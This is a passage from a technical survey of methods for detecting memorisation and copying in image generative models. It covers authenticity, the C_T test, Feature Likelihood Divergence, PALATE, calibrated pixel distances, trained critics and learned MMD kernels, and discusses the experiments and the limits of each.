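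*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) objects that a generator might copy in regions too complicated for clustering to isolate. It acknowledges that the test worked well on many practical examples, but notes that the test's guarantees cover only copying that is visible across the whole dataset.

The test compares individual distances, but it still pools the results. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images are exact copies and the rest match the real distribution. With 10,000 generated images, 10,000 held-out images and a single cell, the expected $Z$ is −1.2, which could easily be chance. With 5% copies, it is −6.1. A small fault in the other images can also hide the copying. If the other 99% are farther from the training set than held-out images in 51% of pairs instead of 50%, the expected $Z$ rises from −1.2 to +1.2.

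### Authenticity

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, wanted a verdict on each generated image. They describe a generator's distribution $P_g$ as a mixture,

$$P_g = A\,P'_g + (1-A)\,\delta_\epsilon,$$

where $P'_g$ produces new images and $\delta_\epsilon$ returns a random training image with a little noise added. The authenticity $A$ is the share of new images. They proposed it alongside separate measures of realism and variety, neither of which penalises a memoriser.

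In the version that Stein and colleagues describe, the test finds the training image $t$ closest to a generated image $x$, and then the training image $t'$ closest to $t$. It classes $x$ as a copy if

$$\frac{\|x-t\|}{\|t-t'\|} < 1,$$

which means that $x$ is closer to $t$ than any other training image is. The score is the percentage of generated images that pass as authentic.

A threshold of 1 flags far too many images as copies. Using DINOv2 features, Stein and colleagues found that only 72.2% of CIFAR-10's test images passed as authentic, so the test classed 28% of unseen photographs as copies. All 13 CIFAR-10 generators had a higher share of images pass, between 76.7% and 94.0%. Less realistic images tend to lie farther from every training image, so they pass more easily.

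As in the nearest-neighbour rule, duplicates in the training set cause the opposite error, and near-copies pass as authentic. This is a serious weakness because generators are especially likely to copy images that occur several times in the training data.

The 28% figure shows that many unseen photographs have a ratio below 1, but near-copies might have ratios far lower, so the features could still separate copies from new images. A stricter threshold, set by checking how many held-out photographs fall below it, could work much better.

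### Feature Likelihood Divergence

In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) tried instead to restore likelihood as a score. They first showed that a held-out Fréchet distance isn't enough, because a memoriser scored better than the best real generators on DINOv2 features with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images as the reference set.

Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) resembles the Parzen window estimate from the start of this subject's history, but it works on features and gives each Gaussian its own width:

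1. Convert all the images into features.
2. Place a Gaussian on each generated image.
3. Adjust the widths of the Gaussians to make the training images as likely as possible.
4. Measure how likely the resulting mixture makes the held-out images.

The third step is what penalises copying. Suppose a generated image lies at a distance $\delta$ from one training image, and its Gaussian only has to account for that image. In $d$ dimensions, the logarithm of the Gaussian's height at the training image is, apart from a constant,

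$$-d\log\sigma - \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is largest when $\sigma = \delta/\sqrt{d}$. The closer the copy, the narrower its Gaussian. An exact copy gets a width of practically zero, so its Gaussian forms a spike on the training image and contributes nothing to the likelihood of held-out images.

The final score is

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\log p(\text{held-out images}) - C,$$

where the logarithm is an average over the held-out images and the constant $C$ makes a perfect generator score zero. Lower is better. A generator with unrealistic images or too little variety also scores badly, because its Gaussians lie too far from some of the held-out images.

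To isolate overfitting, Jiralerspong and colleagues also compute FLD on the training images and subtract the held-out FLD from it. A negative difference indicates overfitting. They score each generated image by the highest density its Gaussian reaches at any training image.

They tested the FLD difference on CIFAR-10 by gradually replacing images generated by PFGM++, a model related to diffusion models, with training images. They altered both kinds of image in the same way, for example by blurring them, so that realism stayed roughly constant while copying increased. All the measures used DINOv2 features.

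| Measure | Response to altered training images |
|---|---|
| FLD difference | Detected copying under every alteration, but less strongly under large ones |
| $C_T$ | Detected copying under all but the largest alterations, and only when copies made up a large share |
| Authenticity | Fell as copying increased, but never far enough to indicate overfitting |
| Fréchet distance gap | Usually moved in the right direction, but erratically and by little |

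These results are good evidence that DINOv2 features preserve much of the information that identifies a particular photograph. If a blurred training image had been no closer to its original than a blurred new image was, no test on those features could have detected the copying. Large alterations weakened the signal, so the features don't preserve this information under every change.

The experiment gives less evidence about whether FLD can detect a few copies. A mixture can still assign high likelihood to held-out images if most of its Gaussians are centered on new images, even when others have shrunk to spikes. When Dziarmaga and colleagues mixed generated images with training images, FLD rose sharply only as the share of training images went from 80% to 100%. Jiralerspong and colleagues likewise found that realism and variety affect FLD more than copying does, except when every image is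 a copy. They argue that realism and variety should matter more, because a generator that makes some copies can still be useful.

The scores for individual images are more helpful for finding rare copies. When Jiralerspong and colleagues ranked each CIFAR-10 generator's images by these scores, they found near-copies from every generator, especially of one car that appears several times in the training set. For PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, images 1% of the way down the ranking were still near-copies. This suggests the features can help find copies even when they make up only about 1% of the output, though a person still has to compare the generated images with the training images they match.

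### Staged reconstructions and real generators

Stein and colleagues tested authenticity, $C_T$ and an FLD-based measure first on deliberately made copies, then on generators that had copied training images without being set up to do so. The FLD-based measure was the percentage of generated images whose Gaussians assigned a higher likelihood to the training images than to the held-out images.

For the staged test, Stein and colleagues used a 62-layer variational autoencoder trained on faces. Such a network can reconstruct a photograph by passing information about it through the layers in order. They used information from the photograph up to a chosen layer, called the depth, and random values after that. The faces were new at depth 0 and closely resembled the originals at depth 41.

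They generated 30,000 images at each of eight depths and compared the images' DINOv2 features with those of 63,000 training images and 7,000 test images. Authenticity fell from nearly 100% at depth 0 to 20% at depth 41. $C_T$ was positive at shallow depths and became increasingly negative beyond depth 15. The FLD-based measure also changed in the expected direction, but only slightly.

At depth 41, 80% of the reconstructions were closer to a training face than that face's nearest neighbour was. The reconstructions weren't pixel-for-pixel copies, so this is further evidence that DINOv2 can recognise near-copies. But the test was easy, because every image came from a training photograph.

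The results were much worse for the 13 CIFAR-10 generators. Stein and colleagues estimated how much each generator copied by searching for matching pixels, then checked whether the three measures agreed with these estimates. On DINOv2 features, none of the measures showed a clear relationship with the amount of copying.

They then replaced the training set with test images, which had not been used to train the generators. For $C_T$, which already needs test images, they split the test set into two halves. A measure of memorisation should then have detected none, apart from the few test images that closely resemble training images. But the authenticity and $C_T$ scores were nearly the same as before.

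This result removes the usual reason for trusting either score. The same difference in authenticity between two generators appears when copying is impossible, so something else must be causing most of it, and we can't conclude that the generator with lower authenticity copies more. Stein and colleagues think that authenticity mainly reflects realism and that $C_T$ mainly reflects a loss of variety.

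The small share of copies is enough to explain why the scores hardly changed. If about 1% of a generator's images are copies, removing the originals from the reference set can change authenticity by only about one percentage point, while the CIFAR-10 generators differed by as much as 17 points. With 10,000 images of each kind, 1% copying would also change $C_T$ by only about one, while the generators' scores ranged from 43 to 69. Those scores are all strongly positive, so $C_T$ didn't detect copying even in the generators that did copy. The swap therefore shows that the scores are poor measures of memorisation, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 features can't recognise copies.

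### Which faults the tests confuse with copying

Stein and colleagues confirmed the confusion with two-dimensional points, which need no encoder. They drew 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from a mixture of five Gaussians and compared them with points from hypothetical generators. One sampled the true distribution, one returned only the centres of the five Gaussians, one returned only training points, and one sampled Gaussians 4.5 times too wide.

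| Generator | Authenticity | $C_T$ | Modified $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 41.2% | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the five centres | 20.0% | −16.14 | −0.86 |
| Only training points | 0.0% | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| Gaussians too wide | 77.3% | 18.42 | 1.37 |

Authenticity was below 50% even for the perfect generator. $C_T$ was correct in that case, but it gave a strong false alarm for the generator that returned only the centres. The centres lie where the training data is densest, so they are close to training points without being copies.

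Stein and colleagues modified $C_T$ to try to fix this, with results in the last column. The modified score measures the distance from each training point and each test point to the nearest generated point, and tests whether the training points are closer. If a generator lacks variety or realism, its points should be equally far from both sets, so the fault shouldn't affect the comparison, but copying affects only the distances from the training points.

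The modified test flagged only the memoriser. On the real CIFAR-10 generators, it was less affected by other faults than the original test, but it still didn't correlate well with the amount of copying. Its values for these generators ranged from 0.56 to −1.56, much closer to zero than the memoriser's −16.71, as we would expect if only a small share of their images were copies.

Stein and colleagues repeated the comparison with other encoders. The table shows whether each measure moved in the right direction as copying increased.

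| Encoder | Authenticity | $C_T$ | Modified $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | Yes | No clear trend |
| SwAV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP | No clear trend | Slightly | Strongly |
| DINOv2 | No clear trend | No clear trend | Yes |

The more powerful generators tended to copy more, so a measure that responds only to image quality can correlate with copying in the expected direction without detecting any copies. With 13 generators, it is hard to separate this effect from actual copy detection, so the results do not establish that Inception-v3 or SwAV recognises copies better than DINOv2.

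### The calibrated pixel distance

Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, using pixels instead of features. For a generated image $x$, let $t$ be the nearest training image and $t_1, \dots, t_k$ the $k$ training images nearest to $t$. The calibrated distance is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\|x-t\|}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|t-t_i\|}.$$

The search flags $x$ as a copy if this ratio is below a chosen threshold, and the share of flagged images is the memorisation ratio.

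The division is necessary because some photographs have a small pixel distance to many others. A picture of a small aeroplane in a clear sky may be close to hundreds of other pictures of sky, while a picture of a crowd is far from almost every other picture. A distance that is unusually small for the crowd picture may therefore be ordinary for the sky picture.

Authenticity uses the same ratio, with $k=1$, a threshold of 1 and features in place of pixels. Averaging over more neighbours makes the ratio less vulnerable to duplicates. With $k=50$, the setting Stein and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a single duplicate of $t$ lowers the average distance in the denominator by about 2%. With $k=1$, the same duplicate can lower the denominator almost to zero.

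This search produced clear pairs of exact copies on CIFAR-10, but it has several costs:

- No single choice of $k$ and threshold worked for every generator and dataset. Stein and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, faces and bedrooms, but $k=3$ for ImageNet, where they searched only within each class.
- Someone has to tune these settings by looking at the matches. Stein and colleagues therefore advise against using the memorisation ratio to compare models, although they recommend reporting it.
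- Small changes in position or colour can move a near-copy a long way in pixel terms, so the search can miss it.
- It can also raise false alarms. On ImageNet, some flagged images were no more similar to their supposed originals than other training photographs were.

Stein and colleagues also ran a small search with DINOv2 features on the more complex datasets, and the matches were about as convincing as those from the pixel search. Most came from classes whose training photographs were already very similar, so it was hard to tell whether the generator had copied a particular one or had learned what the whole class looks like. We can't distinguish these cases with an encoder alone. We would also need to know how often held-out photographs from the same class match a training photograph equally well.

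### PALATE

PALATE, a score by Dziarmaga and colleagues, returns to comparing whole sets of images and is meant to give the benefits of FLD with less computation. In their tests, FLD ran out of memory at 30,000 ImageNet images, but PALATE didn't.

Let $H$ be the squared MMD between the generated and held-out images, and $R$ the squared MMD between the generated and training images. Both use DINOv2 features and a Gaussian kernel. When the sets are equal in size,

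$$\mathrm{PALATE} = \frac{H}{H+R}.$$

A generator that is equally close to both sets scores 0.5. Dziarmaga and colleagues interpret a higher score as a sign of memorisation, and say it approaches 1 for a generator that memorises. A second score, $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$, averages PALATE with a rescaled version of $H$ so that it also reflects realism and variety.

In a mixing experiment on CIFAR-10, $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$ rose steadily as training images replaced generated ones, without FLD's late jump. PALATE also rose when the images were blurred or otherwise altered, though it worked less well under severe distortions, as did the other measures.

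The results on real generators are less convincing. Seven CIFAR-10 generators had PALATE scores between 0.4994 and 0.5003, with only one above 0.5, while five ImageNet generators scored between 0.5016 and 0.5058. By Dziarmaga and colleagues' rule, the ImageNet generators memorised more. But Stein and colleagues' pixel search found exact copies from most CIFAR-10 generators and no conclusive ones on ImageNet.

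PALATE also ranks the five ImageNet generators in exactly the same order as image quality does. DiT-XL-2 has the highest PALATE score and the best Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, and the other four follow in the same order on both. The formula makes such a pattern likely, because

$$\mathrm{PALATE} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{H-R}{2(H+R)}.$$

Two generators with the same gap between $H$ and $R$ get different PALATE scores if one makes better images, because better images have a smaller $H+R$. In a revised version of the paper, PALATE computed with DINOv3 features had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the memorisation ratio on CIFAR-10. Its rank correlation with image quality was higher, at about 0.89 by our calculation.

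Nor does a memoriser always score close to 1. It does if its output is the same set of images as the training sample used for scoring. But suppose a generator returns random images from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and we score 10,000 of them against 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dziarmaga and colleagues' estimator includes comparisons of each image with itself, which add to both distances. With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the average similarity of a real image to itself and to another real image, the expected distances are

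$$H \approx (a-b)\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}+\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right), \qquad R \approx (a-b)\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right).$$

The factor $a-b$ cancels, so PALATE is about $2.2/4 = 0.55$ for any kernel and any encoder. If only 1% of the images were copies and the rest were perfect, PALATE would be about 0.5005. The other images therefore dilute the effect of copies on PALATE, as they do on the MMD gap, even with better features.

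The choice of kernel may add to the problem. PALATE takes its kernel width of 10 from CMMD, where every feature vector has length 1. DINOv2's vectors are evidently much longer, because the published scores imply that the rescaled $H$ for PFGM++ is about 0.92 out of 1. This would mean that PFGM++'s images are almost completely unlike real ones, yet people trying to tell them from real photographs were wrong 44% of the time. The kernel is probably so narrow that nearly all pairs of different images have a similarity close to zero, so comparisons of images with themselves dominate the estimate. Dziarmaga and colleagues found that $M_{\mathrm{PALATE}}$ kept changing as they added images, which fits this explanation.

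Stein and colleagues' swap of the training and held-out sets would not be a useful check on PALATE, because it turns a score of 0.505 into 0.495 by arithmetic alone, whatever caused the original difference from 0.5. A better control would replace the training set with a second held-out set and measure how much the score differs from 0.5.

### Why ImageNet generators appear to overfit more

FLD gives the same puzzling result as PALATE. In Jiralerspong and colleagues' tests, the difference between training and held-out FLD ranged from 0.18 to −0.35 for CIFAR-10 generators and from −0.40 to −0.99 for ImageNet generators. A lower difference suggests more overfitting, so every ImageNet generator appeared to overfit more than any CIFAR-10 generator.

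Near-copies could account for some of this, but they were rare even among the images from DiT-XL-2, which had the largest difference of all.

Another explanation is that ImageNet's training and validation photographs differ in DINOv2's feature space. Stein and colleagues' Fréchet distances, extrapolated to infinitely many images, are 1.0 between CIFAR-10's training and test photographs but 12.4 between ImageNet's training and validation photographs. DINOv2's training data drew on common classification datasets and may have included ImageNet's training photographs. If so, DINOv2 could give those photographs slightly different features from photographs it had never seen, as Inception-v3 probably does.

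As with the FID gap on ImageNet, FLD and PALATE could then indicate overfitting in a generator that had copied nothing. This false signal would be clearer for better generators, because their faults would hide less of the difference between the training and held-out images. To rule it out, we would need held-out images for which the encoder had been trained on both sets or on neither.

### Encoders trained to detect copies

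General-purpose encoders recognise many near-copies, but they weren't trained to. SSCD, the copy-detection network that Chandrasegaran and colleagues used to remove duplicates from their dataset, was trained to match an image with edited versions of itself and to separate it from all other images. That training is much closer to detecting copies than classifying objects or matching captions is.

SimCLRv2 has a similar training task, which left it worst at matching human judgements of distorted images. But ignoring such distortions helps an encoder find cropped or recoloured copies. The best encoder for scoring realism may therefore be a poor choice for finding copies, and the two tasks can use different encoders.

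The advantage is clearest when a near-copy looks like an edited photograph. A generator can also redraw a scene with the same objects in the same places but new textures and shading, which isn't a usual kind of edit. Whether SSCD would match such an image to its original depends on how well its training generalizes to these changes. As with any other encoder, one can test this by measuring the distances for known near-copies and for held-out photographs, then checking how much the two sets of distances overlap.

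Partial copies are harder to detect with any of these encoders, because each one summarises the whole picture in a single vector. If a generator places a copied dog in a new garden, the garden also affects the vector, and the nearest training image may show a different dog in a similar garden. Comparing smaller regions would remove much of the background's influence, but the extra comparisons would produce more chance matches between ordinary patches of grass or sky, so the threshold would have to be even stricter.

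## Does a network trained for the comparison detect overfitting better?

All the encoders discussed so far learned their features from other tasks, such as classifying photographs. The alternative is to train a new network for each generator, only to tell its images from real ones. The better the network does this, the worse the generator's score. Researchers call such a network a critic, and the score a neural network divergence.

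In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) proposed using this divergence to detect copying. They accepted that KID works at least as well as FID, but doubted that pretrained features discriminate well enough to reveal overfitting.

### Training a critic from scratch

The divergence between the real distribution $p$ and the generator's distribution $q$ is

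$$D(p,q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(f(x), f(y)\big),$$

where $x$ is a real image and $y$ a generated one. The class $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function that the chosen network can compute, and $\Delta$ measures how well $f$ separates the two images. If $\Delta$ is just the difference $f(x)-f(y)$, this is the definition of the MMD with a network in place of the kernel.

Gulrajani and colleagues tested a version called the CNN divergence:

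1. Set aside real images that the generator never trained on.
2. Start a new critic with random weights. It has three convolutional layers and turns a 32×32 image into a single number.
3. Train it for 100,000 steps, in batches of 256, to give real images higher numbers than freshly generated ones. A penalty discourages the output from changing too steeply between similar images.
4. Use the critic's final loss as the score. Lower is better, because it means that the critic could hardly separate the two kinds of image.

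The held-out images are new to the generator but not to the critic, which trains on them.

They compared a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a memoriser of the same training set. Higher is better for the Inception Score, and lower is better for the other scores.

| Score | GAN | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
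| CNN divergence against training images | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| CNN divergence against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The CNN divergence against test images is the only score in the table on which the GAN beats the memoriser. FID does reflect the copying, since the memoriser's FID is about 5 points worse against test images than against training images, while the GAN's doesn't change. But on test FID alone, the memoriser still scores much better than the GAN.

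### Why a critic can notice a finite set of images

A generator that has memorised the CIFAR-10 training set can produce only those 50,000 images. The critic sees about 25.6 million generated images during training, so it sees each memorised photograph about 512 times. This repetition lets it learn many of them individually and assign them low values. Held-out photographs don't match the memorised ones, so the critic can tell the two sets apart even though both contain only real photographs. The critic can't learn individual images this way if the generator keeps producing new ones.

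MMD with a fixed kernel can't do this, because its functions are too smooth to single out individual points. The same smoothness makes MMD easy to estimate from small samples.

Gulrajani and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Suppose a score computed from $m$ generated images is always accurate to within $\epsilon$. Suppose also that one generator is good and a second only samples from $m^2$ stored outputs of the first. A batch of $m$ images from the second contains no repeats about 60% of the time, and such a batch could equally have come from the first. The two generators' true scores therefore can't differ by more than $2\epsilon$. By this argument, the "sample efficiency" that Jayasumana counts among MMD's advantages is a drawback for detecting memorisation.

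In another experiment, they trained a GAN on 32×32 ImageNet photographs and asked how many training images a memoriser would have to store to get a better held-out score than the GAN. It would need 32 images with the Inception Score, 1,024 with FID, 32,768 with a critic that had a quarter of the full critic's channels in each layer, and more than a million with the full critic.

The last figure also shows how heavily the critic weights novelty. The GAN's images scored better than a collection of hundreds of thousands of real photographs, even though they were less realistic. That ranking makes sense for a benchmark meant to reward new images, but not for a measure of realism.

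These results also do not show that the critic's features recognise copies better than pretrained features do. The memorisers returned exact copies, which match their originals under any encoder. The CNN divergence also differs from FID in using a different distance and hundreds of times as many generated images, and either difference could explain its success.

### A memoriser can still beat honest generators

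In a second comparison, on CIFAR-10's test images, the training set, standing in for a generator that memorises, scored 14.62, and the best GAN scored 12.97. PixelCNN++, which produces an image one pixel at a time, scored 16.17 and a variational autoencoder scored 18.11, both worse than the training set. A generator's CNN divergence, good or poor, therefore doesn't show whether it copies.

The GAN may also have had an advantage. Its training used the same kind of loss as the critic, and the critic closely resembles a standard GAN discriminator. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also chose the GAN from 64 trained models, and each of the other two generators from only ten.

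*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2020) describes a generator that can make a critic's score misleading. The generator picks a stored handwritten digit at random and adds new random noise to every pixel. It can produce only noisy copies of the digits it has stored, but it never produces the same image twice.

Adding noise to the digits improved their score, although it should have made them easier to tell from clean ones. With the strongest noise, which left the digits recognisable, 1,000 stored digits scored much better than 60,000 clean ones. The critic also gave the same score to noisy sets built from 10,000 and from 60,000 digits.

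This critic was a small fully connected network trained for 20,000 steps, so the result doesn't show that the CNN divergence would fail in the same way. A better critic might have used the noise to separate the two sets. But the experiment shows that a critic that succeeds with exact copies can fail with near-copies such as the noisy digits. In Jiralerspong and colleagues' tests, by contrast, DINOv2 features still revealed blurred copies.

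Thanh-Tung and Tran's remedy is to generate a fixed set of 60,000 images once and train the critic only on those. The critic can then memorise the noisy images too, and more noise made the score worse, as it should. The drawback is that 60,000 outputs from any generator form a finite set, so the contrast between a memoriser and a generator that produces new images is much weaker than with unlimited sampling. Some contrast remains, because a memoriser of 60,000 digits would repeat some of them and give only about 38,000 different images. For the GANs they tested, the fixed and unlimited versions gave similar scores, which suggests that ordinary GAN outputs contain much less of this noise.

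### Do critics find overfitting in real GANs?

Gulrajani and colleagues also scored one GAN at regular intervals during its training. The GAN had 18 million parameters and trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs at 32×32 pixels. Each time, they trained three new critics, one on 10,000 of the GAN's training images and two on separate held-out sets of the same size. The two held-out scores were close to each other, but the score against training images was substantially better.

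This gap is stronger evidence of overfitting than Xu and colleagues found with MMD and the nearest-neighbour test in GANs trained on thousands of images. The sets were the same size, so the usual sample-size bias doesn't explain it. But the held-out score kept improving until the end of training, so longer training did no harm by this measure. The gap also doesn't show that the GAN produced recognisable copies.

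Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran a similar check and found no overfitting. They split the training images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA in half, trained GANs on one half, and then trained separate critics to compare the generated images with each half. The two scores were close, as were the FIDs. One set of critics, with only 8 channels, showed a gap on CIFAR-10, but it disappeared when critics with 64 channels scored the same generator.

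Their critics were given only as many generated images as real ones, 25,000 for CIFAR-10. That is enough to detect complete memorisation, because the generated set would contain many copies of images from one half of the data and none from the other, but the critics could have missed a weaker tendency to copy.

Their experiments also show why the critic has to be independent of the GAN. On CIFAR-10, the GAN's own discriminator could tell generated images from training images, but did no better than chance when test images replaced the training images. New critics trained on the same problem generalised well.

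### Choosing a kernel for test power

A milder form of training keeps the MMD and learns only its kernel. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, choose the kernel that gives a statistical test the most power, meaning the highest chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With many images, this is approximately the kernel that maximises

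$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the estimated MMD varies from sample to sample. Maximising the MMD alone would not work as well. Multiplying a kernel by ten makes the squared MMD ten times larger, but it does the same to the random error, so the test gains nothing.

A kernel chosen to separate two samples will also fit chance differences between them. Sutherland and colleagues therefore choose the kernel on one part of the data and run a permutation test on the rest.

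Sutherland and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits from a GAN that people could tell from real digits only 52.4% of the time. A computer could tell them apart easily, because the generated digits had small pixel-level artefacts. To make the problem harder, they turned every pixel black or white, which hardly changed how the digits looked.

They then compared three Gaussian kernels, each at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the width set by the usual median rule, the test detected the difference in 42% of trials. With a width chosen for power, about a fifth as large, it detected the difference in 57%. With a kernel that also learned a separate weight for each pixel, it detected the difference in every trial. This kernel's witness function showed that the GAN produced slightly too many slanting 1s and too few upright ones, an error that few people would notice by looking at the digits.

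Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, replaced the pixel weights with a deep network $\phi$. Their kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the learned features and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The small constant $\epsilon$ guarantees that the whole kernel is characteristic, even if the network gives two different images the same features.

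The table shows how often three tests detected a difference, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The first four rows compare real handwritten digits with digits generated by DCGAN. The last row compares CIFAR-10's test images with CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later and intended to match the original.

| Comparison | Gaussian kernel, best width | Classifier's accuracy | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
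| 200 digits | 18.8% | 19.3% | 55.5% |
| 400 digits | 36.3% | 64.6% | 99.6% |
| 600 digits | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 digits | 89.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 31.6% | 45.2% | 74.4% |

The classifier in the third column is a network trained, much like a critic, to tell the two sets apart and then tested on new images. Liu and colleagues show that this is almost a special case of their method, because a classifier's accuracy minus one half is the MMD for a kernel that uses only the classifier's yes-or-no answers and so keeps less information than a full kernel.

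Training the network for test power instead of classification helped more than switching to the deep kernel. With 400 digits, a test based on the classifier's average output detected a difference 70.6% of the time. Switching to the deep kernel raised this to 80.3%, and keeping the original test but training it for power raised it to 93.5%.

These are large gains over simple kernels on pixels, but neither paper's image tests include a kernel on Inception-v3 features. Liu and colleagues say that borrowing features from another task, as KID does, can work quite well. But they object that the features may not suit the particular difference between the two distributions, and that this is hard to know in advance.

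### Would a learned kernel notice copying?

A test can detect a difference between generated and held-out images even when the generator hasn't overfitted. The DCGAN digits could have failed the test because they were badly drawn, and CIFAR-10.1 failed it although both it and the set it was compared with contain only real photographs. If researchers collect new held-out images after a generator has finished training, a sensitive test may respond to how they collected the photographs and make a generator that hasn't overfitted look as if it has.

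A learned kernel could still detect a memoriser on the separate test split, because the memoriser's new outputs come from the same stored images as its old ones. But to learn those images, the kernel would need far more generated images than these experiments used. Suppose a generator has memorised 50,000 photographs, and we use 1,000 of its outputs to choose the kernel and another 1,000 for the test. Only about 20 of the test outputs would match an image used to choose the kernel.

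A split would also remove a bias from the CNN divergence. With 10,000 held-out images, the critic trains on each about 2,560 times and can memorize them too, in which case even a perfect generator would score above zero. Testing the critic on a second held-out set would correct this but leave fewer real images for training.

### What a trained critic costs

Each evaluation of the CNN divergence requires training a network and generating about 500 times as many images as a standard FID. This is practical for a GAN, which produces an image in one pass, but much less practical for a diffusion model that needs dozens of steps per image.

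The score also depends on the critic's design. Reducing the channels to a quarter cut the number of photographs a memoriser needed from over a million to 32,768, so a published score means little without the exact network and training schedule. Within one implementation, the score was stable, with a mean of 5.51 and a standard deviation of 0.03 across 50 critics trained on the same GAN. But Gulrajani and colleagues warn that a different software framework, or even a different driver version, could change the result, so laboratories would all have to use the same implementation.

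Held-out images are often scarce too. To see whether a small set is enough, Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs against 10,000 ImageNet photographs and again against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, so the small set was probably adequate for ranking these GANs, though not for measuring the true divergence.

*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) distinguishes "evaluability", which requires only a reliable comparison of two generators, from "estimability", which requires an accurate value. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove that a finite held-out sample is enough to evaluate critic-based distances, up to multiplicative and additive errors, if the critic's outputs are bounded. These errors could still put generators with similar scores in the wrong order.

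Finally, a critic can detect artefacts that people don't see, as one did in the digits with faulty pixels. This is useful for finding bugs, but if the artefacts alone are enough to separate the two sets, training is unlikely to teach the critic much about copying.

### A test on diffusion models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test of a trained critic in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*. They trained a teacher diffusion model on CIFAR-10, then trained student models on between 64 and 65,536 images it generated. Because the teacher can produce unlimited images, its output could stand in for the true distribution. Students with few training images reproduced them, those with about 4,096 made poor images, and those with the most made new images close to the teacher's.

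The neural network divergence did not follow this change. It got worse for the students that produced poor images, and it was the same for students trained on 256, 512, 8,192 and 65,536 images, even though the first of these mostly memorised and the last did not. FID, KID, CMMD and the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features did not improve steadily either, because they reacted to the poor images in the middle of the range.

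Zhang and colleagues gave each score 50,000 generated images, far fewer than the CNN divergence uses. The smaller sample can't fully explain the critic's failure, since a student that had memorised 256 images would have repeated each about 195 times. The critic's design or training is a more likely cause. If so, the result shows that a critic can fail in practice, but it doesn't refute Gulrajani and colleagues' argument.

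Their own measure, the probability flow distance, did improve steadily. It gives the student and the teacher the same starting noise and measures the distance between the two resulting images, using features from SSCD, the pretrained copy-detection network. So fixed features were good enough once the images were paired. But the method needs access to both models' denoising process, and real photographs have no such teacher.

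### What researchers use instead

Other recent work on memorisation often relies on fixed features or simple distances. *M3-Score* (2026), a score for generated radiology images, measures realism with an MMD on pretrained features and reports memorisation separately. The MMD uses Gaussian kernels with widths set by the median rule. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) uses Inception-v3 features to compare generated digits' distances to their nearest training digits with their distances to the nearest held-out digits. It found no sign of memorisation, but warns that the test could miss rare copies.

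*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) compares 500 images from each generator with up to 2,000 training images and as many held-out ones. A permutation test that shuffled images between the two real sets 199 times detected all four diffusion models that copied, each trained on at most 500 images. Using the same test with a critic would require training 199 more critics, one for each shuffle, unless the critic had trained on separate images.

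Trained classifiers have been more successful at a narrower task, deciding whether a particular image was in the training set. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) does this with a simple classifier, based on what a generator produces when given the image as a starting point. The paper trained the classifier on one dataset and one version of Stable Diffusion, then tested it on images that another version had memorised. It identified 90% of the training images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. To use this method, someone must already have the image they suspect the generator memorised.
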